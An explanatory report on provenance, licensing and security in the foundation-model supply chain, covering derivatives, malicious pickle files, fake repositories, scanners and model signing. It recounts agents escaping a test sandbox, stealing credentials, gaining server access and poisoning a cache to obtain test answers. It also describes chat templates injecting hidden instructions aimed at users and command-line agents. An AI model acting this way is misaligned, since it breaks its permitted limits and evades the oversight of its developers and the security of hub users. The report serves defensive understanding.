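# Provenance, Licensing and Accountability for Vulnerabilities in the Foundation Model Supply Chain

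## How a foundation model reaches its users

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text and images from the web, and that other people then adapt to many uses. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation services run on these models. Most people who use one never deal with its developer. Other firms and hobbyists modify the model, convert it to other formats, store it for download, run it on their own servers or build it into products. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues that open models now carry the same kind of supply-chain risk as ordinary software. If a model does damage, somebody has to work out where it came from, who can fix it and who must answer for the harm, and much of that depends on exactly what each party passed to the next.

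### Weights and training

A foundation model is mostly a set of numbers called weights. A language model, for example, takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) by doing a long series of multiplications and additions. The program that does this arithmetic is fairly short and often public. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, often billions of them, and they hold nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design.

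The weights start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. In symbols, for weights $\theta$ and a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

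by repeating the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. After trillions of tokens the developer has a base model, a model that others can start from. Usually the developer also trains it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. At no point does anyone write the model's behaviour down line by line. A person who opens the finished file finds numbers, and can't point to one of them as the reason for a bad answer.

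The best-known source of such files is Hugging Face, the largest public model hub (a site where people upload and download models). Each model there has its own repository. According to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a repository typically holds the weight files, a page called the model card, and often a configuration file. The card describes the model in prose and may open with a header of machine-readable fields for details such as the licence and training datasets. The uploader fills in these fields and may leave them blank.

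### Four ways of making a derivative

A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model. The best-known method is fine-tuning, which continues training the finished weights on a smaller and narrower set of data. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Another version uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, for example, the modifier replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ and $A$ of rank 16 hold 131,072 in total, under 1% as many. The modifier can publish the adapter alone, but it is useless without the base model.

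Modifiers can also remove behaviours from a model, by further training or by editing the weights directly. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included two altered copies of a DeepSeek model. Both titles still included the original developer's name, along with "uncensored" in one and "abliterated" in the other. These are the usual labels for versions whose makers have tried to remove the tendency to refuse requests.

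Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. In the simplest case the new weights are a weighted average, $\theta = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$. Averaging requires two models of identical shape, and it usually works only if both derive from the same base, because otherwise weights in the same position have unrelated functions in the two models. The merged model has two source models, each with its own history and licence.

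In distillation, a modifier sends many prompts to one model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains another (the student) to reproduce them. The modifier does not need the teacher's weights, so they can distil a model that nobody outside its developer has ever downloaded. The student's files will contain none of the teacher's weights.

Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and a little over 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A typical quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale $s$ for each block, and stores each weight $w$ as the whole number $q$ closest to $w/s$. With 4 bits, $q$ has sixteen possible values, for example $-8$ to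 $7$. If $s$ is 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 and becomes 0.14 when the model runs. These errors are tiny and usually change the model's answers little, but any test results the developer published are for the original weights.

People also apply these methods one after another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million Hugging Face models as family trees, with base models at the roots and links from parent models to their children. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which covers 2.2 billion downloads, found that 7% of model downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

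### Downloaded weights and API access

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control over them. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, inspect its internals, test it as they like and change it in any of the ways above. But the weights don't include the training data, which limits what inspection can reveal. None of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Longpre and colleagues found that models that disclose their training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. For most models downloaded now, users can therefore inspect every weight and still not know what the model was trained on. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower term "open-weight" to "open-source". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand,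 2026) uses "open-weight" for any model whose weights are available on Hugging Face, whatever its licence.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't push it to users. Everyone with a copy has to notice the new version and download it, and those who fine-tuned or quantized the old one have to repeat that work. The developer or the hub can also delete the repository, but this is even less effective because it only stops downloads from that address, and copies elsewhere keep working.

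Nobody has a list of those copies, either. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once and run a large deployment from its own machines, that cloud services may keep cached copies, and that some traffic goes through other hubs such as ModelScope. So a developer who finds a serious flaw has no reliable way to count or reach the users who need a warning.

An API model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer's program sends it text over a network and gets text back. Only the provider can inspect the weights, so everyone else has to study the model by sending prompts and reading the replies. Customers can steer it with written instructions, and some providers let them fine-tune a private version, which also stays on the provider's servers. The provider alone decides when to update the model, and an update can reach every customer the same day. This helps when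 there is a flaw to fix, but it also means the model can change overnight while keeping the same name, so a business that tested it in March may be selling something slightly different in April. If the provider switches the model off, customers have no copy to use instead.

The two routes often overlap. A hosting company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it through an API, and platforms such as OpenRouter, whose traffic Lambert and Brand use as a second measure of demand, pass customers' requests to such models. The host, not the original developer, then has a provider's powers over that copy. A customer sees a model name and a price, and mostly has to trust that the host is running the original files at the original precision.

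### How large the ecosystem is

Hugging Face's public counter showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, up from the 2,669,500 that Wu and colleagues found on 28 February. The hub had gained more than half a million models in eight months, or over 2,000 a day. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the hub for $12.9 billion. In September 2026, clients that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories, according to *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the hub's fall report.

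Most of these models have almost no users. After Wu and colleagues excluded repositories that were less than six months old or too small to contain a real model, 967,002 remained, and only 66,909 of those had two or more likes. Downloads are even more concentrated, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of them, according to figures that The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) takes from the hub's August report.

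Models often reach users through intermediaries rather than directly from their original developers. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. It described individuals and small groups that quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. One of these, a community account called Unsloth, was by August the third-largest source of models that others build on, according to a passage of the August report quoted by Constellation Research. The same report, as summarized by The AI Wire, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen published 54.

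Users seem to prefer the conversions, at least for some models. On Hugging Face's October trending list, a new model called flint had 14,000 downloads from its developer's page and 178,000 from Unsloth's GGUF version. The hub counts file requests, and automated systems request the same file repeatedly, so these figures are only a rough guide to the number of users. But a gap of more than twelve to one suggests that many people who run flint did not get it from its developer.

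Derivatives are harder to count than models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. The August report had 151,448, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that month that there were over 300,000. The figures differ partly because the number of derivatives grew, and probably also because the definitions vary. Lambert and Brand, for instance, exclude GGUF conversions and models with five or fewer downloads. They identify the rest through the model card's `base_model` field, where the uploader names the parent model. If the uploader leaves that field blank, this method does not count the model as a derivative.

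### An imaginary chain

Researchers can trace some real chains from end to end. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started from 1.9 million Hugging Face models, followed the `base_model` and dataset fields upstream, and then searched public GitHub code for programs that load the models. They found 124,278 complete chains from dataset to model to application, involving only 6,664 models. The code of commercial products is rarely public, so this method misses most of them. An invented example shows more clearly who does what.

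Suppose a developer trains a base model and publishes the weights. A modifier, such as a small company, fine-tunes the model on questions and answers about medicines. A repackager with a pseudonymous account on a model hub quantizes the modifier's model to 4 bits and uploads it. An integrator, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product, sells an app that reminds people to take their tablets. The integrator uses the repackager's file because the model can run on a phone without an internet connection. A user asks the app how much of a painkiller he can take with his blood thinner, gets a number that is too high, and ends up in hospital.

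No one in this chain sees all of it. The developer may never learn that the modifier exists, and the modifier didn't ask for a 4-bit copy. The integrator sees only a file name and an account name, and the user sees only an app. If the integrator had used an API model, the chain could be as short as provider, integrator and user, with only the provider holding the weights.

Provenance is the record of where a model came from, who made it and by what steps. Lineage is the part of that record that covers the earlier models and datasets it derives from. In the example, the integrator's provenance record may well stop at the repackager's model card. One of the more popular entries on the October list at Hugging Face, with 1.73 million downloads, had a name that began "Qwen3.8-27B-TURBO-Fable-Cold-Fusion", followed by nine more words and numbers. Users can easily guess the base model from the name,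 but they can't tell whether "Fable" refers to Anthropic's model of that name or, if it does, what the uploader took from it.

A licence is permission from the rights holder, usually with conditions, to use, copy or change a model. Publishing weights and licensing them are separate acts, and licence terms vary widely. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit to make a system do harm or give up what it should protect. The wrong dose in the example is a flaw, but it is a vulnerability only if someone could cause it on purpose. Accountability means having to answer for a flaw, whether by explaining it, repairing it or paying for the damage. In a chain this long, the party who must answer for a flaw may not be the one who can repair it.

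### Three kinds of flaw

The integrator's engineers now have to find out what caused the wrong dose, and the possible causes are very different. They might find that the app code that assembles the question drops everything after the first medicine, so the blood thinner never reached the model. This bug is in the software around the model, which includes the programs that load the weight files, run the arithmetic and pass the output to other tools. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line and ship an update without changing the weights.

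The fault may also lie in the delivered files, if those on the phone differ from the ones their publisher meant to release. The download may have broken off halfway, or the repackager may have attached the wrong configuration file, so that text is split into the wrong tokens. Someone may also have swapped the file deliberately, since people do upload malicious files to hubs. Comparing the file with a trusted copy, or checking the publisher's cryptographic signature if there is one, would expose a swap or a broken download. Neither check would expose a wrong configuration file that the repackager published to everyone. In each case, replacing the faulty file with a correct one fixes the problem.

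The third possibility is a flaw in the model's learned behaviour. Every program works and every file is the one its publisher intended, but the model still gives the wrong dose. The flaw may come from the developer's training data or from bad examples in the modifier's. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so someone has to retrain the model or edit its weights, test the result, and distribute the new file all the way down to the phone. Other derivatives of the same model may have inherited the flaw or lost it in further training, so each one needs its own test.

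Quantization makes the boundary less clear. If rounding the weights turned a right answer into a wrong one, comparing copies of the file would show no difference, because the repackager published exactly the file it meant to. It makes sense to class this as a flaw of behaviour, even though training didn't cause it. But neither the developer's weights nor the modifier's give the wrong answer. To trace the error to quantization, the engineers would have to put the same question to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the 4-bit copy, so they need to know which base and fine-tuned models the copy came from.

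## Public model hubs and attacks on downloads

The integrator in the tablet-reminder example probably fetched its model with one line of code. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, such a line looks something like `AutoModel.from_pretrained("organization/model-name")`, and it loads the model into memory in a few minutes. Loading takes several steps, and at each one the programmer trusts somebody they may never have heard of.

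### From a name to a running model

The library first turns the name into an address. The part before the slash is an account on the hub, and the part after it is one of that account's repositories. The programmer trusts that the account belongs to whoever its name suggests, but anyone can register an unclaimed name. Prompt Risk DB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who registered an unverified Hugging Face organisation under a company's name. The company's employees took it for the official account, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

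An account name can also pass to a new owner. Suppose the repackager closes its account and the hub lets somebody else register the name. The newcomer can create a repository with the old title, and every app that still uses the old path will download the newcomer's files. The integrator's code hasn't changed, so its engineers have little reason to check the files. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a deleted name. Otherwise, everyone whose scripts or tutorials mention the old path has to notice that the original author has left.

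Next the library selects a revision, a saved version of the repository. If the programmer doesn't specify one, the library downloads the newest. The account's owner, or anyone who steals the owner's access token, can then change what the app downloads for as long as it keeps fetching the model.

Encryption stops outsiders on the network from replacing the files during the download. It shows that the files came from the hub's server, but not who uploaded them. Many companies also download through an internal cache, which they must then trust as well, so that a hundred machines don't each fetch the same 54 gigabytes from the hub.

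The library then turns the files back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. Here the user trusts both the file and the program that reads it. The risk depends mostly on the file format.

Some repositories also contain Python code, usually because the model has a design that the library doesn't support. Transformers does not run this code unless the programmer sets `trust_remote_code=True`, according to the security blog Hive Security. The uploader's code then runs with the user's permissions, so it can read any file or password that the user can. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog published on 24 November. An AI agent had uploaded a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed the library to a password-stealing program, which ran before the library read any weights.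 The program first stole data from the machine on which it was made. A second upload from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The hub disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

### Pickle, safetensors and a flaw in PyTorch

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, has long relied on it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions for a very simple computer, which Python simulates to rebuild the saved object piece by piece. Most of the instructions only do things like adding a number to a list. But some fetch a function by name from the software on the user's machine, some call a function with chosen inputs, and some alter objects outside the model.

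Legitimate files need these instructions too. To rebuild a table of weights, for example, the instructions fetch PyTorch's function for building tables and call it with the right shape. An attacker can write a file that instead fetches the function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command of their choice. Python executes both files the same way, so the attacker's command runs while the model is loading, before the user sends it any input.

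Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions. The file begins with a header that lists each table of weights with its name, number format, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader only reads the list and copies the numbers. It can also check the size of each table. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of 16-bit numbers must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader rejects any file that the listed tables don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't attach anything at the end. GGUF files also hold data rather than instructions, but the programs that load them ignore whatever comes after the last table.

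The safetensors format only removes the risk that loading a model's weights will run arbitrary code. The repository can still contain malicious Python code, and the weights can contain a backdoor that someone trained into the model.

Many publishers still use pickle files. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of those 929 repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one of OpenAI's files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

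Users who need these files can restrict the loader by setting `weights_only=True` in `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function. The file may then use only a short list of approved functions. The person who reported CVE-2025-32434 (a CVE identifier is a public number for a specific vulnerability) noted that PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe, and showed that a malicious file could still run code in it. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to and including 2.5.1 as affected. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

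Other software relied on the safer mode. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, had turned it on to fix a loading flaw in vLLM. According to Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, this fix had no effect on machines with an older version of PyTorch. A second flaw in the same mode, CVE-2026-24747, followed in January 2026. It let a crafted file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. OSV (2026) lists PyTorch 2.10.0 as the fixed version.

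Whether a pickle file is safe to open in this mode depends on the user's version of PyTorch, which neither the hub nor the file's publisher can control. A restricted loader also still carries out instructions from an untrusted file, though it allows fewer kinds. Safetensors loaders can have bugs too, but they do much less with the file, so there are fewer places for a bug to matter. Tight restrictions can also block harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that works out a separate list of approved functions for each library, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' own evaluation.

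### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

Attackers can use a model's web page to persuade users to run malicious code, even without a dangerous file format. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The attackers had copied the model card of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) identifies one difference in the instructions, where the fake card told users to download the repository and run a script, either `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

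The loader script first printed fake training output to look like a real loader. Then, in a function whose name suggested a routine integrity check, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

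The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that a program could easily generate, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many of the downloads were by people, or how many of those people ran the script. Some of these accounts also followed another user, who two weeks earlier had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same loader and with names that imitated popular derivatives of Qwen, DeepSeek and other models.

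Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. By then its popularity had probably helped the attackers more than it had warned anyone. A script can inflate the download count by requesting the same file thousands of times, and likes only require accounts. Since most legitimate models have hardly any likes, a few hundred fake ones lift a repository above nearly everything else on the hub. The trending list then shows it to real users, some of whom download it and push the numbers up further. A high count built up over years by many independent users is harder to fake, but the counter doesn't show newcomers how the downloads accumulated.

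### Instructions in chat templates

In November 2026 Düzgün found a less noticeable method of attack using GGUF files. Language models come with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. It normally adds things like markers between the user's words and the model's. The programs that run GGUF models keep the template in a restricted environment, where it can't reach the operating system, but it can still add sentences to the conversation that never appear in the chat window.

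An account called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows remote-control program at the end of each file, in a part that loaders don't read. A few days later, it rewrote both models' templates to include hidden instructions to begin every answer with a command that would start the program if a user copied and ran it. In models from a second account, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false instruction to download and run a script. That attack targeted AI agents with command-line access.

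The template half of the attack also works with other formats. A safetensors model has the same kind of template in a separate file, so a strict weight format doesn't prevent this half of the attack.

Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads of the five malicious models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled them. When Faisal wrote, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site where people get models for their own computers.

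### What scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on its site. In 2025 it was the only major hub with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Most scanners read a file without running it and check the functions it uses against a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. This is fast, but files can use the same function to help rebuild a legitimate model or to attack a computer.

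In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) load and run each model in a separate process and record its system calls. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They then checked how many of the 41 the existing scanners detected. Also in 2026, Qin and colleagues measured false alarms by running three of the same scanners on 706 harmless pickle files from popular repositories. The table compares the two sets of results.

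| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models detected | False alarms among the harmless files it could read |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 56% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 80% | 99.6% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | not tested |

Among the three scanners with figures for both detection and false alarms, those that caught more malicious files also raised more false alarms. Fickling's 80% detection rate means little in practice because it also flagged nearly every harmless file. ModelScan appears precise, but it couldn't read about three in ten of the files in Qin and colleagues' tests.

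The detection rates may also overstate how well every scanner works, because they leave out models that all the tools missed. The 41 models are the ones that Ali and Case's own system found, and that system only catches a model that does something harmful while being monitored.

False alarms matter a great deal because malicious models are so rare. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about one in 2,560. If a scanner flagged a quarter of all harmless models, a reviewer would have to check about 640 false alarms for each malicious model. The real ratio would differ, since pickle files are probably more dangerous than the average upload, but few users would keep reading warnings at anything like that rate. Hugging Face's own labels have a similar problem. Of the 8,859 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample with a valid scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and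 21 were labeled "unsafe", all 21 of which Qin and colleagues counted as harmless.

Both groups built their systems to do better. Qin and colleagues' scanner works through the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and assesses each function by how the file uses it. On their test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Ali and Case report no false alarms on a different test set, with a median time of 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, one machine could check 2,000 new models, roughly a day's uploads to Hugging Face, in about seven hours, though slow cases would add to that. Both groups tested their own tools, and attackers haven't yet had much time to adapt to either.

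Counts of malicious models are hard to compare over time, so they are weak evidence of whether the problem is growing. Zhao and colleagues, who built a scanner called MalHug, reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, a figure that Ali and Case cite as earlier work. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and found only five, but was looking for tricks in GGUF files and only at models still online. Ali and Case counted 41 across many more formats but describe only two as real-world malware. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and stayed on the hub for three days before they detected it, with 108 downloads. The other 39 presumably include demonstrations by researchers.

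### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The attacks described so far all came from accounts that anyone could have opened. An intruder in the hub's own servers might be able to change files in accounts that users have good reason to trust. Hugging Face had such intruders in July 2026. They were agents running on OpenAI's models, and they had escaped from a test environment onto the internet while OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the agents had worked out that the hub might hold the solutions to the test and were trying to steal them.

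The agents began with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 of these in a public dataset on the hub and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Hugging Face's servers automatically open uploaded datasets, for example to display the first few rows. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset in a format that lets one file refer to data in another, and set the reference to files on the server itself. The server read those files and returned their contents, which included production credentials. A second flaw, in how the servers handled templates in a dataset's settings, then let the agents run their own commands.

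Hugging Face had closed a similar route a year before the July attack. Until July 2025, a dataset could include a Python script that ran when someone loaded the dataset with the company's library, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. The later attack shows how hard it is to find every place where a server that should only read a file can end up running instructions in it.

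Within 13 hours of first running code at Hugging Face, the agents had administrator-level access in several of its clusters (groups of servers that work together). OpenAI's report lists 41 dataset-processing workers where the agents ran code and four private code repositories they downloaded. The agents also changed one private repository and opened a draft proposal to include the change in Hugging Face's software, but nobody merged it.

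Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and said the company had found its published software packages clean. A fuller account followed on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test.

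*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post about both companies' accounts, argues that Hugging Face's findings are good evidence that these agents left public models alone, but much weaker evidence that an intruder who wanted to alter a model would have failed. These agents were looking for test answers. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still got one secret that contained 136 keys, and they obtained write permissions.

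If an intruder altered a model in a trusted account, users would download it from the right address over an encrypted connection and see nothing wrong. A checksum on the same page wouldn't help, since the intruder might be able to change it too. To notice the change, users would need a hash they had recorded earlier or a signature the publisher had made with a key kept outside the hub. Anyone who finds a user's access token with write permission, as the agents did 14 times, can replace that user's models without breaking into the hub.

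### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face identifies each revision by a hash, a short string computed from data. Changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different string. A programmer can pin a revision by putting its hash in the loading call, and the library will then request that version even if someone uploads a new one later. Branch names and version tags are easier to read but don't give the same protection, because the repository's owner can move them to different files.

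According to Faisal, the Mir2k account uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November and rewrote their templates on the 26th. Somebody who pinned one of the models on the 25th would have kept the earlier template. The Windows program would still have been on their disk, but the model's replies wouldn't have included a request to start it. Pinning also helps when an account name passes to a new owner, because any replacement files have a different hash and the download fails with an error.

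A hash only protects users if their software recomputes it from the downloaded files. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's internal download cache. They got it to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one, so any machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine received it. Checking the download against the correct hash would have caused a machine to reject the substitute.

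Pinning doesn't protect the integrator if the version it chose was already malicious. If the model's Python code is in a separate repository, the integrator has to pin that code too. A pinned app also doesn't receive corrections automatically. If the modifier publishes a version that fixes the wrong dose, the integrator's engineers have to work out whether the new files are a repair or an attack before changing the hash by hand.

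## Signing models and recording how they were built

A pinned hash protects the integrator only if the hash came from a trustworthy source. A digital signature lets anyone check that the files are the ones the publisher signed, whatever hubs and caches they have passed through.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, the usual hash function in model signing, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which programs print as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash. There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must have the same hash, but nobody has published such a pair, so in practice comparing two hashes is as good as comparing the files.

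But anyone who swaps a file can also compute the new file's hash. A signature additionally requires a secret. The publisher's software picks a random number $d$, the private key, and multiplies a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve by it to get the public key, $Q = dG$. This is quick, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover $d$ from $Q$. To sign data with hash $h$, the software picks another random number $k$ and computes

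$$r = x(kG) \bmod n, \qquad s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n,$$

where $x$ is a point's first coordinate and $n$ is the number of points that multiples of $G$ can reach. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. A verifier computes $s^{-1}(hG + rQ)$. Since $Q = dG$, this equals $s^{-1}(h + rd)G = kG$, so its first coordinate should match $r$. If someone has changed the data, $h$ is different and the check fails. Making a new valid pair for the changed data requires $d$.

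This proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this data. Users still need to know whose key it is.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

On 4 April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free program for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team that trains a foundation model is usually not the team that deploys it, and that a hub does not show that an uploaded model is the one its developer intended. In June an OpenSSF working group made the signature format a separate standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the standard.

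A model is usually a folder of files. The signing program lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, and the publisher signs the manifest. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file and every signature would still be valid.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the program packs this into one file, normally called `model.sig`, without changing the model's own files. The program puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files, and puts the statement and its signature in an envelope. The envelope goes inside a Sigstore bundle, which also contains what a verifier needs to check the key.

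Publishers can choose how to show who owns a signing key. With a plain key, each user must already have the right public key. With a certificate, a company called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account, and the certificate names that account.

The manifest should cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and wrapper code open to changes. The attack it describes uses those unsigned files, so signing and checking the whole release would prevent it. Signing only the weights would also have failed to detect the chat templates that the Mir2k account rewrote.

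Signing is quick for all but the largest models. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed it on a server with 240 gigabytes of memory. The 30-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds, while the 405B version, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent reading and hashing the files, and the signature itself added about half a second. A verifier also has to hash the files, but the remaining checks take about 6 milliseconds.

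### How Sigstore works

A publisher who signs with one private key for years has to keep it secret all that time. Sigstore, a public service originally built for open-source software, avoids this by making a new key for each signature.

The publisher logs in with a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account. The signing program creates a key pair and sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate, typically valid for only 10 minutes, that ties the key to the account. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which is not needed again, and sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor. An automated training job can sign the same way, using its own identity instead of a person's.

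Rekor's operators can add entries to the log but are not supposed to change or remove any. Rekor hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To prove that the log contains an entry, Rekor needs to supply only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion entries. The program stores this proof in the bundle, so users can check it offline, even years after the certificate has expired.

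The log is meant to expose misuse, but it can't prevent it. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it to Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, an authority that issued certificates for websites. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that if a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log. This only helps if someone at the company checks. The log also doesn't record where people download the files. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher who uploads a signed file to two registries leaves identical signatures on both.

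### A worked example with three files

Suppose the modifier in the medicine example publishes a toy model made of three files, each containing a single character. Real files are much larger, but anyone can check the hashes of these files in a few seconds.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 2 | `d4735e3a` |
| `tokenizer.json` | 3 | `4e074085` |
| `weights.safetensors` | 1 | `6b86b273` |

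The modifier signs this manifest. Somebody then changes the weights file from 1 to 0, which alters a single bit, and its hash now begins `5feceb66`. The integrator's program checks the manifest's signature, which is still valid, then hashes the three files. Verification fails because one hash doesn't match the manifest. In a similar Red Hat test with a real IBM model, the program reported "Signature mismatch" after a tester deleted `config.json`.

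The attacker could also put the new hash in the manifest, but the modifier's signature would no longer match the manifest. So the attacker logs in to Sigstore with their own email account, signs the new manifest and replaces the modifier's signature with their own. All the hashes then match, the signature is mathematically valid, the certificate is genuine, and the public log contains an entry for the signature. Only the email address on the certificate is wrong. It might be `medmodel.releases@mail.example` instead of `releases@medmodel.example`.

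For this reason, the verification command requires the user to specify which account and login provider they expect. Verification fails if the integrator enters the modifier's real address, but the command prints "Verification succeeded" if they copy the address from the attacker's model card. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it this way too.

Certificates from a commercial authority need the same care. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users of Granite 5.0 and later models to check that the certificate leads back to DigiCert, which issues certificates to many organisations. Users also have to compare the program's output with three certificate fingerprints listed in the instructions. A user who skips this comparison may accept a signature from another DigiCert customer.

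### Recording how a model was trained

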